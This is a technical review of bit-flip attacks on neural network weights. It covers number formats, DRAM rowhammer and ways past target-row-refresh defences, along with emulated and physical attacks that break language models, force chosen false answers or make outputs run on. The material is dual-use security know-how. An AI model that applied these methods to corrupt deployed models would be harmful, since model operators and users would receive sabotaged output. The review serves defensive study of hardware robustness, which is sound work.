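# Simulated Bit Flips in Model Weights and Real Rowhammer Attacks on Memory

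## How weights are stored and how rowhammer flips their bits

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that it learns in training and then uses to turn inputs into outputs. A large language model has billions of them, stored in memory as strings of bits while the model runs. A bit-flip attack changes some of those bits after training to break the model or alter its behaviour. In most research on such attacks, a researcher loads the model, uses software to overwrite one bit of a stored weight and measures what the model then does. This is called an emulated bit flip, and it involves no hardware fault. A physical bit flip comes from a disturbance of the memory hardware. The best-studied way to cause one on purpose is rowhammer, in which a program opens certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to them.

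Flipping a few bits of a model's weights in software can ruin the model. In *SBFA* (2025), a single flip was usually enough to push language models to near-zero accuracy. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), one well-chosen flip took each of three reasoning models to 0%. On their own, these results show only that the model would fail if that bit changed. Whether an attacker can change it on a real machine depends on the memory chip, where the weights lie in it and any error correction, all of which the software experiments leave out.

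### Number formats and a worked flip

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits sets the scale, and the remaining mantissa bits fill in the digits. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the value of a weight as

w = (−1)^s · m · 2^(e − bias)

where s is the sign bit, m is a number from 1 up to 2 that the mantissa bits spell out, e is the whole number in the exponent bits, and the bias is a constant (15 in the 16-bit format) that makes negative exponents possible. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. FP16 has 1, 5 and 10. Many language models use a different 16-bit format, BF16, which keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32 and cuts the mantissa to 7.

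FP16 cannot represent a weight of 0.1 exactly. The nearest value is about 0.09998, with sign bit 0, exponent bits 01011 and mantissa bits 1001100110. The exponent bits encode 11, so the scale is 2^(11 − 15), or one sixteenth, and m is about 1.5996. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent bits to 11011, which encode 27. The scale becomes 2^12 and the weight becomes 6,552, which is 65,536 times its original value. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead changes the weight by about 0.00006, and flipping the sign bit makes the weight negative without changing its magnitude.

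Flipping exponent bit j, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). The top exponent bit in FP16 is bit 4, so flipping it changes the weight by a factor of 2^16.

The direction of the flip also matters, especially in real memory. Any FP16 weight with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Trained weights are mostly far smaller than that, so the ruinous flip is nearly always from 0 to 1. Only a rare large weight can have that bit flip from 1 to 0, which shrinks the weight to almost nothing.

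Weights from 1 up to 2 are a special case because the flip sets all their exponent bits to one. The floating-point standard reserves that pattern for infinity and for "not a number", an error value that spreads through every later sum it enters. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an FP32 weight of 1.5 as its example and gives the result of the flip as about 3.1 × 10^38, but under the standard the result is "not a number".

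In the INT8 format, as *BitHydra* (2025) describes it, software scales each layer's weights by a step size and rounds them to whole numbers that fit into 8 bits. The top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so values range from −128 to 127. The value 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit turns it into 10000101, which is −123. If the step size is 0.02, the weight changes from 0.1 to −2.46. This is a large error, but a single flip can't move a weight by more than 128 steps. A flip from 1 to 0 can also do harm. For example, −5 has a 1 in its top bit, and changing that bit to 0 turns the value into 123.

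The table works out the same two flips for a weight of about 0.1 in each format.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Value after the top exponent bit flips | Change when the lowest bit flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10^37 | about 0.000000007 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^37 | about 0.0005 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 6,552 | about 0.00006 |
| INT8, step size 0.02 | 8-bit whole number | −2.46 (top bit) | 0.02 |

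Measurements on running language models agree with the arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) corrupted intermediate results of the computation, rather than stored weights, one bit position at a time. When the small model Phi answered a set of yes-or-no questions, flipping the top FP16 exponent bit cut accuracy to about 63%, while accuracy stayed above 80% for every other position. The paper also ranks formats by how well a model recovers from a flip: integers first, then FP16, FP32 and BF16. It attributes BF16's last place to its larger exponent field. That explains why BF16 does worse than FP16, but not why it does worse than FP32, which has just as many exponent bits. BF16 probably does worse than FP32 because exponent bits make up half of a BF16 value and only a quarter of an FP32 value, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit one.

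Storing weights as integers does not guarantee protection, however. When limited to INT8 weights, the *SBFA* attack still often succeeded with one flip and never needed more than seven.

### DRAM, refresh and rowhammer

A running model's weights are stored in dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. Each DRAM cell holds one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. Cells that share a control wire form a row, and many thousands of rows form a bank. *ScaleDisturb* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that for each access, the memory controller activates a row, which brings the whole row's contents into a row buffer, and then reads or writes the requested part there. It must close that row before opening another in the same bank. In the graphics memory that *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) studied, a row holds one or two kilobytes,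 enough for 512 to 1,024 FP16 weights.

Capacitors leak charge, so the controller refreshes each row by reading it and writing the same values back at full charge. It does this every 32 to 64 milliseconds in CPU memory and at least every 32 milliseconds in GPU memory. A refresh recharges a cell that has lost some of its charge, but if the cell has lost so much that it reads as the wrong value, the refresh writes the wrong value back, and the error remains until a program overwrites it.

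Rowhammer is a race against this schedule. Every activation of a row slightly disturbs the cells in rows physically close to it, and the disturbance drains charge from them. The row that the attacker activates again and again is the aggressor row, and the nearby row whose bits flip is the victim row. The rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit in a given chip. If the attacker reaches it before the victim row's next refresh, the bit flips, though the attacker never wrote to the victim row and may have had no permission even to read it. (Holding a row open for unusually long has a similar effect, which researchers call RowPress.)

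Attackers need fewer activations to flip a bit in newer memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues cite earlier laboratory tests that put the threshold at 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power relative. The graphics card they tested needed about 12,300, and its memory allows up to roughly 500,000 activations in one refresh period. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) attributes the trend to manufacturers packing more storage into each chip, which makes cells smaller and puts them closer together.

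The first scientific study of the effect appeared in 2014. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of that study, reports that 110 of 129 memory modules were affected, the earliest from 2010. Onur Mutlu, one of the researchers, recalls in *Retrospective* (2023) that an ordinary program without special privileges could induce flips on several real systems. This violated a basic guarantee of computer memory, that a program's accesses to its own data don't change other programs' data. Within a year of the first study, Google's Project Zero team had built the first working exploit.

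Rowhammer lets an attacker flip only some of the bits in memory. Some cells, called true cells, store a 1 as charge, while others, called anti cells, store a 0 as charge. Rowhammer drains charge, so a true cell tends to flip from 1 to 0 and an anti cell from 0 to 1. The ruinous FP16 flip is from 0 to 1, so it needs an anti cell. Most cells do not flip under a given attack, and those that do tend to flip repeatedly, at what *RowHammer and Beyond* (2019) calls "consistently predictable bit locations". This repeatability makes it possible to build a fault map, a record of which cells in a particular memory device flip and in which direction. A map of one device is of little use for predicting which cells will flip in another.

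Chip makers responded with target row refresh, or TRR, which *PVAC* (2026) dates to the DDR4 generation. A TRR chip tracks heavily activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early, using part of the time reserved for ordinary refresh. *Loaded Dice* (2026) reports that typical trackers have 4 to 28 entries per bank, while a bank has many thousands of rows. Other designs sample activations at random. An attack gets through if the chip fails to record the real aggressor rows. Disturbance from several aggressors also adds up in the victim row, so a defence that counts each aggressor's activations separately has to act well before any one of them reaches the threshold.

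In 2020 Mutlu and his collaborators refuted manufacturers' claims that DDR4 chips with TRR were free of rowhammer. Researchers have since also evaded TRR on some DDR5 and graphics memory. The DDR5 standard adds stronger measures: a command that gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes and a separate activation counter for every row. In 2025 Lin and colleagues wrote in *GPUHammer* that they knew of no commercial system that used either.

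DRAM comes in several families, and the evidence on rowhammer differs between them. DDR is the main memory of desktop and server CPUs, and LPDDR is used in phones and other low-power devices. Most of the rowhammer literature concerns these two. GDDR is graphics memory, mounted around the GPU chip on consumer cards and on workstation cards such as Nvidia's RTX A6000. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, stacks several DRAM dies, and in Nvidia's range only server GPUs such as the A100 and H100 have it. Cells, rows and banks work alike in all four families, but the families differ in how fast a program can activate rows, how often the memory is refreshed and which defences the maker has built in.

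Some memory also has an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair or detect flipped bits. The common type, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit in a protected block and detects two.

### What a physical attack needs and an emulated one skips

The *Groundhog* paper is a good example of how much an emulated study can take as given. Lin and colleagues searched there for weight bits whose change keeps a language model from ending its answers, so that the customer pays for thousands of useless words. They assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and rents time on the same server, and they leave the flipping itself to rowhammer in a short paragraph. They ran their experiments on A100 GPUs, a type on which the *GPUHammer* team had tried rowhammer and seen no flips. None of this affects what they measured, because software changed the bits. But anyone who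 wanted to carry out the attack would still have to meet these conditions:

1. The attacker runs code on the device that holds the weights, and the two parties' data share a memory bank. This can happen when several customers take turns on one GPU. Nvidia offers a mode that divides a GPU's memory between customers by channel and another that reserves whole GPUs for one customer, and according to Lin and colleagues in *GPUHammer* either one prevents their attack.

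2. The memory chip is vulnerable to an attack that gets past its defences. The *GPUHammer* team flipped bits on an A6000 but got none on an A100 or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. They could not tell whether the reason was a higher threshold, a better in-chip defence or, on the A100, built-in ECC that repaired single flips unseen. HBM is not immune as such: Wang and colleagues flipped bits in three HBM2 chips on a laboratory test board, with refresh switched off.

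3. A flippable cell lies at the right offset and flips in the right direction. An FP16 weight takes up two bytes, and its top exponent bit always falls at the same place in the second. A flippable cell at any other place hits some other bit, usually a harmless one. Moving the model to a different position in memory changes which weight the cell falls on but, so long as weights start on even byte addresses, it never turns a cell in the first byte into one in the second. The offset also depends on the format. The A6000 had cells in the right place for FP16 and none in the right place for FP32.

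4. The victim's weights end up on that cell. This is memory placement, and it is awkward because the attacker can only test memory that the attacker's own program holds. The attacker has to map the cells, give the memory up and rely on the victim's software to receive exactly that piece. The *GPUHammer* team managed this with a memory manager that reuses freed memory at once. They did not attempt it with Nvidia's standard one, which waits longer.

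5. The hammering causes few collateral flips, meaning unwanted flips alongside the wanted one. Most would land in mantissa bits and do nothing, but one in the exponent of another weight could wreck a model that the attacker wanted to keep working. There is a tension here with the need for a flippable cell in the right place. A chip with few such cells rarely offers the right one, and a chip with many (in Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), *GPUThor*, the count on an A6000 passed 14,000 per bank) offers more strays too.

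6. Nothing corrects the flip before the model uses the weight. The *GPUHammer* attack assumed that ECC was off, which is the default on cards of this type. In *GPUThor* the same group went on to attack an A6000 with ECC on.

Emulating a flip assumes that all of these conditions are met. That is reasonable for studying how fragile a model is, and is a problem only when the result is used to support a claim about what an attacker can do.

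### Untargeted damage and targeted change

How demanding the conditions are depends on what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack aims to make the model useless, whatever its outputs become, and flipping any of a great many bits can do that. *GPUHammer*, by Lin and colleagues, cites an earlier simulation, *Terminal Brain Damage*, in which almost half of a network's weights could cause serious harm if the top exponent bit flipped from 0 to 1. The attacker needs a memory cell of the right kind, but it matters little which weight is stored there. If one attempt fails, another weight will probably work, and collateral flips only add to the damage.

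A targeted change makes a model give chosen outputs on chosen inputs while it otherwise works normally. *TFL* (2026) makes this kind of change to language models. Only a few bits are useful to the attacker, and many others must stay unchanged. The *Groundhog* attack makes answers run on while mostly preserving their content. That puts it between ruining a model and changing it in a targeted way, but it has the same requirements as a targeted change. It flips bits in the router, the component that decides which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each word. *Not All Errors Are Equal* puts the router at less than 0.1% of such a model's parameters, so a random flip would miss it more than 999 times in 1,000. The attacker needs one of a few particular bits to sit in a memory cell that rowhammer can flip in the right direction, without causing harmful flips nearby. A rowhammer attack that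 ruins a model on real hardware is therefore only weak evidence that the same hardware would allow a targeted change.

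## Experiments that flip weight bits in software

Emulating a flip takes only a program that overwrites one stored bit and changes nothing else in memory. The altered weight affects every later input, as a physically flipped weight would until someone reloaded the model. Restoring the bit undoes the damage at once, so a program can try thousands of bits one after another.

The studies differ mainly in what they assume the attacker knows and can control. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) calls attackers surgical if they can flip a chosen bit at a chosen location, and blind if they can cause flips but not control where they land. Either kind may know the model's design and weights (white-box) or nothing about the model (black-box). Knowing the weights hardly helps blind attackers, because they can't choose which bits to flip. Most of the work below assumes a surgical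 attacker with white-box knowledge and a small batch of test data.

White-box knowledge is often a fair assumption for language models, since many providers serve models whose weights anyone can download. Control over exactly which bits flip is harder to justify, and papers tend to justify it by citing other papers' rowhammer results. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) cites earlier work for the claim that an attacker who has profiled a memory device can flip a single bit at any address. The fault map from profiling gives an attacker much less control than that, since most cells never flip.

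### Searched flips and random flips

Rakin and colleagues tried to break image classifiers whose weights are small integers because they considered floating-point networks too easy a target. In their simulations, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen floating-point weight could disable ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. A flip changes an integer weight much less, so the attacker has to choose the bit carefully. They called their method for choosing bits progressive bit search.

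The method relies on gradients. A network's loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and the gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training uses gradients to lower the loss, and the attack uses them to raise it. If g is the gradient for an 8-bit weight with step size Δ, the gradient for its top bit, which counts as −128 steps, is −128·Δ·g, and for any lower bit k it is 2^k·Δ·g. The top bit always has the largest gradient in absolute terms, so the search mostly comes down to finding the right weights. It repeats four steps:

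1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the gradient for every bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, flip it if that would push the loss up, measure the new loss and restore the bit.
3. Compare the layers and make permanent the flip that raised the loss most.
4. Start again on the damaged network, and stop once accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing.

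The search needs the measurement in step 2 because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and flipping a top bit is a large change. The attacker doesn't need correct labels because the search uses the undamaged network's outputs in their place.

Flipping 13 bits chosen by a search cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. The network has 93 million weight bits. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 of them at random, accuracy fell by only 0.6%. The number of flips needed depends partly on which images the search uses. In 60 trials with smaller networks, it ranged from 6 to 50.

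The same network therefore looks robust when bits are flipped at random and fragile when an attacker chooses them. Tests with random faults give a reasonable estimate of the damage from accidental flips, but a poor estimate of the damage from a targeted attack.

Hong and colleagues asked how many of a network's weights have at least one bit whose flip causes serious harm, defined as a loss of more than 10% of the original accuracy. They studied 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights. For the eight small digit-recognition networks, they flipped every bit of every weight. Testing VGG16 this way would have taken 942 days because it has 138 million weights. They therefore tested only the exponent bits in larger networks, and only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights in the largest.

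In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights had a damaging bit. The researchers broke the results down by flip direction for five networks, and all of the roughly 1.56 million damaging flips in those five went from 0 to 1.

The share of weights with a damaging bit is close to half because the effect of a flip depends on the weight's sign. If a flip makes a positive weight enormous, the resulting values overwhelm all others in the later layers. A hugely negative weight mostly produces negative values, which these networks' activation function, ReLU, replaces with zero. The one exception was a network whose activation function lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights had a damaging bit.

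A damaging bit in half the weights does not mean that half of all flips do damage. Counting only the top exponent bit, which is one bit in 32, Hong and colleagues put a blind attacker's chance of success per flip on VGG16 at 1.32%. They consider this a lower bound. (They also ran simulations with flips measured on real memory chips.)

Far fewer bits are useful for a targeted change than for general damage. In the smallest digit-recognition network, 10,972 of 21,840 weights could cause serious damage, but only 141 could make the network classify a particular 4 as a 6 while reducing its accuracy by less than 5%. The researchers identified that pair of digits as one of the more vulnerable.

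Later researchers extended the search in several ways. For example, *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) looks for the smallest set of damaging flips in floating-point networks.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Language models have billions of weights, so testing each bit is impossible. They also tend to crash when a flip produces an infinity, and a crash is easy to notice. *SBFA* avoids infinities by accepting a flip only if the new value lies between the smallest and largest weights already in that layer. It then ranks each weight by its gradient multiplied by the largest change that a permitted flip can make. The search skips stretches of a layer that can't beat the best candidates found so far. On Qwen3-14B, it calculated 15,569 scores instead of 14.8 billion.

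The limit on values rules out the extreme exponent flips that dominate *Terminal Brain Damage*, but a single flip still reduced each of the seven BF16 models to 0% on both benchmarks. One benchmark, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%, so the models presumably no longer gave answers in the expected form. Each accuracy comes from only 100 questions and the best of three runs, but that hardly matters when a model falls from 77% to zero.

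*SBFA* also counts how many different single flips can each push a model's accuracy below random guessing. In BF16 the count ranged from 7 to 62, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU, it was 40 out of about 240 billion weight bits. The true number is surely higher, because the search examined only a short list of candidates and excluded every flip that would produce an out-of-range value.

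The software that converted these models to INT8 left some small groups of numbers in floating point, which matters for defences. When the search was limited to the integer weights, five flips cut Gemma3-12B's MMLU score from 64% to 4%. When the search also included the floating-point numbers, one flip cut the score from 73% to zero.

*TFL* describes a targeted attack that aims to make a model give a particular false answer to each of two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the highest mountain in the world. The search favours flips that make the false answers more likely and penalises those that hurt performance on unrelated material. The attack succeeded on all three models tested, in both BF16 and INT8, with 3 to 14 flips.

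*TFL* is less clear about how normally the models worked afterwards, because its main comparison gives no scores for the undamaged models. It includes a rival attack, PrisonBreak, which made 50 flips without producing the chosen answers. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 36% after *TFL* and 61% after PrisonBreak. The other two models show gaps of about 20 points. Since PrisonBreak is unlikely to have improved the models' factual recall, *TFL* must have reduced it considerably. It did much less damage to arithmetic and reading comprehension.

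The number of flips needed and the damage they do also depend on the false answer chosen. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo took four flips in one set of runs. Making it give two invented answers, "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", took 32 and did more damage elsewhere. A few flips can push a model towards an answer it already gives some probability, but an arbitrary answer takes far more.

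*TFL* also describes a rowhammer set-up, with a fault map of 5.5 million flippable bits, but it reports no separate results for physical flips. The main test machine had two 4 GB memory modules. An eight-billion-parameter model in BF16 takes about 16 GB, so it could not have fit in that memory all at once.

In the *Groundhog* attack, Lin and colleagues flip bits in the router of a mixture-of-experts model. The router scores the model's many small subnetworks, called experts, and picks the few with the highest scores for each word. Some experts are active mainly when an answer is about to end. Three flips in the router's weights for such an expert can lower its score enough that the router stops picking it, and the model keeps generating text instead of ending the answer.

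Lin and colleagues obtained the paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912% in output length, by switching the experts off by hand rather than by flipping bits. They did the same in their tests on coding agents and on the "thinking" stage of reasoning models. They emulated flips on four models, with uneven results. In Mixtral-8x7B, 111 flips across 37 experts lengthened answers on a news-classification test by 2,510% while accuracy slipped from 84% to 80%, which is what the attack was meant to do. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 18 flips lengthened answers on a sentiment test by 87,300%, but they also broke the model, cutting its accuracy from 92% to 2%. The percentages also look dramatic because normal answers in a classification test are very short. All outputs stopped at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

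The table compares some of these results. The main text of *Groundhog* does not give the number format of the attacked routers.

| Attack | Model | Number format | Flips | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SBFA* | Qwen3-14B | BF16 | 1 | MMLU accuracy from 77% to 0% |
| *SBFA* | Gemma3-12B | INT8, integer weights only | 5 | MMLU accuracy from 64% to 4% |
| *SBFA* | Gemma3-12B | INT8, with leftover floating-point numbers | 1 | MMLU accuracy from 73% to 0% |
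| *TFL* | Qwen3-8B | BF16 | 3 | Two chosen false answers; 52% on TriviaQA afterwards |
| *TFL* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | INT8 | 13 | Two chosen false answers; 36% on TriviaQA afterwards |
| *Groundhog* (Lin and colleagues) | Mixtral-8x7B | Not given | 111 | Answers 2,510% longer; accuracy from 84% to 80% |
| *Groundhog* (Lin and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Not given | 18 | Answers 87,300% longer; accuracy from 92% to 2% |

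### An attack that does not need the weights

All of these attackers know the model's weights and need particular bits to flip. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has no access to the weights, gradients or test data and can use a flip of any bit within certain small parts of the model.

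Those parts are the numbers that quantization leaves at high precision, as in the *SBFA* experiment. They are mainly biases in image classifiers, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and normalization weights in language models, which rescale values between layers. A typical bias in an integer network is a 32-bit whole number with its own step size s, so flipping bit k moves it by s·2^k. The steps are finer than those of an 8-bit weight, but flipping a high bit can move the bias by up to about two billion steps. The network adds the bias to every output in a channel, so one corrupted bias can push the whole channel to its limit on every input.

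Abumandour and colleagues first tested the attack under "ideal placement", in which every bit the attacker selects flips. They chose bits at random from the high-precision parts of ten models. The six image classifiers did no better than guessing within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. The four language models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights each, reached that level within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. On every model, the median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

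For comparison, they spread up to 64 flips at random over all the parameters. Median accuracy barely changed on five of the six image classifiers, and the language models fell to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs. This helps explain the ResNet-18 contrast from 2019. Rakin and colleagues drew their 100 random flips from the integer weights, where few single flips matter. Quantization protects a model against flips in the integer weights, but not against flips in the few numbers it leaves unquantized. In the four language models, those numbers make up less than 0.04% of the stored bits.

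An attack that doesn't require knowing the weights also has an advantage if the owner fine-tunes the model. A list of bits computed from the old weights goes out of date, but the biases stay in the same place. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned the six classifiers for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round, and four of the classifiers dropped to chance accuracy in every run.

The attacker must still know the model's architecture, including the size and type of each block of numbers. The researchers expect an attacker to recover this by spying on shared hardware or by querying the model. The attacker's program must also run on the same machine as the model and get past the memory's rowhammer defences. The vulnerable numbers must be in DRAM, but some accelerators keep them in memory on the processor chip. Because the attacker accepts whichever bit flips, the attack can only do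 untargeted damage and cannot control what the model outputs.

The researchers also carried out the attack with physical bit flips on a desktop computer, and in the median run all four language models' MMLU scores fell to 25%. Most attacks in this section have only software results.

### What success and failure in software establish

A successful emulated attack proves only that the model contains sensitive bits. Abumandour and colleagues give a simple estimate of the chance that rowhammer can flip a particular bit. An attacker may be able to influence which physical page of memory receives a piece of the model, but a weight always sits at the same position within its page. Each page the attacker has mapped therefore gives one chance of finding a flippable cell at that position. If the attacker has mapped m pages and a fraction p of cells can flip, the chance of finding a match for one exact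 bit is about m·p when that product is small.

A gibibyte of memory holds 262,144 pages of 4 KiB. If one bit in 100 million can flip, the chance that any of those pages has a flippable bit in one exact position is about 0.26%. An attacker who accepts any bit in the biases has a chance of at least 94.8% on the same memory. Flip rates vary enormously between memory modules, however. An earlier survey of 40 DDR4 modules, cited by Abumandour and colleagues, found a median of 33 flippable bits per million. At that rate, the same gibibyte would hold about nine suitable pages for one exact bit. A one-flip result like *SBFA*'s may therefore be almost useless to an attacker on one machine but have several suitable pages on another. These estimates don't account for collateral flips or error correction.

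Attacks that need to flip several exact bits are harder to carry out when only some memory cells can flip. Abumandour and colleagues ran the search by Rakin and colleagues on six image classifiers of their own. When every chosen bit could be flipped, the attack reduced four of the six to guessing with 6 to 19 flips. On simulated memory with between 0.01 and 10 flippable bits per million, the same lists of bits never reduced any classifier to guessing, because too few of the chosen bits fell on flippable cells. Attackers usually address this by consulting the fault map during the search. *DeepHammer* (2020) skips any candidate bit that the memory cannot flip in the required direction. Its chosen bits did flip in the simulation, but at the lowest rate of flippable bits, the flips were not enough to reduce any classifier to guessing.

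So the number of flips in an emulated attack is a poor measure of how hard the attack would be on real memory. The number of alternative bits the attacker could use for each flip matters more. In floating-point models, a great many different bits can each cause untargeted damage when flipped, and *GPUHammer* confirmed on a real graphics card that this single-flip attack works. The bits that *TFL* selects may have few substitutes, and the paper does not report how many.

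A model that survives an emulated attack can be assumed to survive a real one only if the emulated attack was at least as capable in every respect that matters. Although real attackers have less freedom, emulated attacks have often been less capable in at least one of these respects.

A model may seem to resist bit flips only because the search for bits to flip was weak. *SBFA* cites an earlier study that flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights and found language models fairly tolerant. *SBFA* could flip other bits too, and needed one flip. *TFL* gives a cleaner comparison because it ran several searches on the same models. A standard search by gradient alone crashed all three models at the first flip. When *TFL* limited that search to in-range values, it succeeded with 8, 20 and 41 flips, while the full method needed 4, 7 and 13. For the invented answers, the search limited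 to in-range values failed on Qwen3-8B even after 50 flips, while the full method succeeded with 32.

A flip budget can also be too small. *SBFA* found no single flip in Gemma3-12B's integer weights that would break the model, but this doesn't show that it would withstand five. On the desktop, Abumandour and colleagues used 16 prepared pages of memory and landed more than 60 flips on average in the vulnerable parts of each language model. A test that stops at ten flips would miss such an attack. Some defences increase the number of flips an attacker needs. Abumandour and colleagues cite one that stores each weight in a single bit, which raises the average number needed to break a small classifier from 28 to 541. Whether an attacker could make 541 flips depends on the memory and on how many of them must hit exact bits.

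Finally, an attacker may target something other than the weights. Several published defences protect only the integer weights, and at least one of them leaves out the biases on the grounds that they are too small for rowhammer to hit precisely. An attacker who accepts a flip anywhere in the biases doesn't need that precision. Other attacks change code rather than the model's numbers. Abumandour and colleagues describe one earlier attack, FrameFlip, that flips bits in the shared library that performs the model's arithmetic, and another that flips bits in the program a compiler generates from the model. An experiment that corrupts only weights cannot show whether a model would withstand either attack.

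## Measurements of which memory cells can be flipped

A sensitive weight bit is useful to an attacker only if it can be stored in a memory cell that flips in the right direction. Researchers look for such cells by filling memory with known data, hammering it row by row and reading it back. For some kinds of memory, they have test boards that send commands straight to the chip. Lin and colleagues noted in *GPUHammer* that no such open-source equipment existed for GDDR6 or the newer kinds of HBM. Measurements of graphics memory therefore come from programs running on ordinary cards, with the chip's own defences active. The number of flippable cells found this way depends on how effective the attack is as well as how vulnerable the chip is.

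### Activation thresholds

The laboratory thresholds given earlier were 139,000 activations for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4. Lin and colleagues add a threshold of about 20,000 for HBM2, and they measured 12,300 on their own A6000. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues measured about 13,000 on another A6000 when they hammered a row on one side of the victim row, and 8,500 when they hammered the rows on both sides.

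These numbers are only loosely comparable. Each threshold describes the weakest cell the researchers found, and both GPU teams hammered only a few banks. A weaker cell elsewhere on the card would lower the figure. Thresholds also vary within one memory type. *HammerSim* (Goswami, Akram and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 45,000 for DDR4, more than four times the number above.

A chip with a low threshold can still have few weak cells. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues measured thresholds between 12,300 and 15,800 on four cards with GDDR6 memory. The A5000 had the highest threshold of the four and by far the most flips. The A4000, with a threshold of 12,400, had the fewest. The threshold measures how hard it is to get the first flip, but to plan an attack on a particular weight, an attacker needs to know how many cells can be flipped and where they are.

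### Getting past target row refresh

Any such count on modern memory also depends on evading TRR, the defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows. In 2020, TRRespass, whose authors included Mutlu, refuted the makers' claims about DDR4 by exploiting the small size of TRR's tracker. If a program hammers enough decoy rows to fill the tracker, some of the real aggressor rows go unrecorded. Hu and colleagues report that TRRespass flipped bits on roughly 30% of the DDR4 modules tested.

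Decoys use up some of the limited number of activations that fit between refreshes, and TRRespass used as many on each decoy as on each aggressor. Blacksmith, published in 2022, exploited a second weakness in the tracker, which records activations only at certain moments. Its patterns activated the aggressors more often than the decoys and still avoided detection. Lin and colleagues report that this worked on a wider range of devices and produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. A related attack, SMASH, synchronized its hammering with the memory's refresh commands, so that a pattern that evaded the tracker once would keep evading it.

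The same approach also worked on DDR5. ZenHammer (2024) flipped bits on some DDR5 memory in computers with AMD processors, and Phoenix (2026) introduced a better way to stay synchronised with refresh. DDR5 chips have built-in error correction, so these attacks succeeded despite two defences.

Graphics memory has a tracker too. *GPUHammer* found no flips until its patterns included more than 16 rows, and concluded that the A6000's memory tracks 16 rows in each bank. A GPU also takes about five times as long as a CPU to fetch data from memory, so a simple hammering program is too slow to reach the threshold. The attack had to issue many requests in parallel and still keep them aligned with refresh.

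### Flip counts on graphics cards

*GPUHammer* found eight flips on its A6000. GeForge, GPUBreach, *GDDRHammer* and *GPUThor*, all published in 2026, raised the count. Lin and colleagues converted the results to flips per gigabyte. The table also gives them as a share of all bits, based on 8.6 billion bits per gigabyte.

| Attack | Memory | Flips per GB | Flippable bits per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
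| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 16 | 0.002 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 18 | 0.002 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 45 | 0.005 |
| *GDDRHammer* | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 758 | 0.09 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 114,488 | 13 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A5000, GDDR6 | 377,552 | 44 |
| Blacksmith | DDR4, highest reported | about 550,000 | 64 |

The *GPUThor* flip counts come from cards with error correction (ECC) turned off. Some of the flips were so close together that ECC could not have repaired them.

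The rates per gigabyte are extrapolated, because nobody hammered a whole card. The figure of 16 comes from eight flips in four banks of an A6000, which hold half a gigabyte of the card's 48. The *GPUThor* figure for the A6000 comes from 57,247 flips in the same amount of memory, after a day of hammering per bank. Raw totals can also mislead, because they depend on how many banks were hammered. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a press report that GeForge produced 202 flips on what it calls the RTX 6000, which is the A6000. At GeForge's rate of 2.2 flips per bank, that total means the attackers hammered about 90 banks, compared with the four that gave eight flips. The same report gives 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, the second GPU model that Wan, in *GeForge*, lists among the project's results.

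*GPUThor*'s headline claim of 23,500 times more flips than *GPUHammer* compares an A5000 with an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both methods on each card, *GPUThor* found 2,602 times as many flips on the A6000, where *GPUHammer* found 22, and 143 times as many on the A5000, where *GPUHammer* found 658. The figure in the *GDDRHammer* row is also low. It comes from a run in which Hu and colleagues hammered the same four banks with both methods, and got 379 flips with their own and 11 with *GPUHammer*'s. When they hammered six banks in parallel on that card, they got 1,869 flips per gigabyte.

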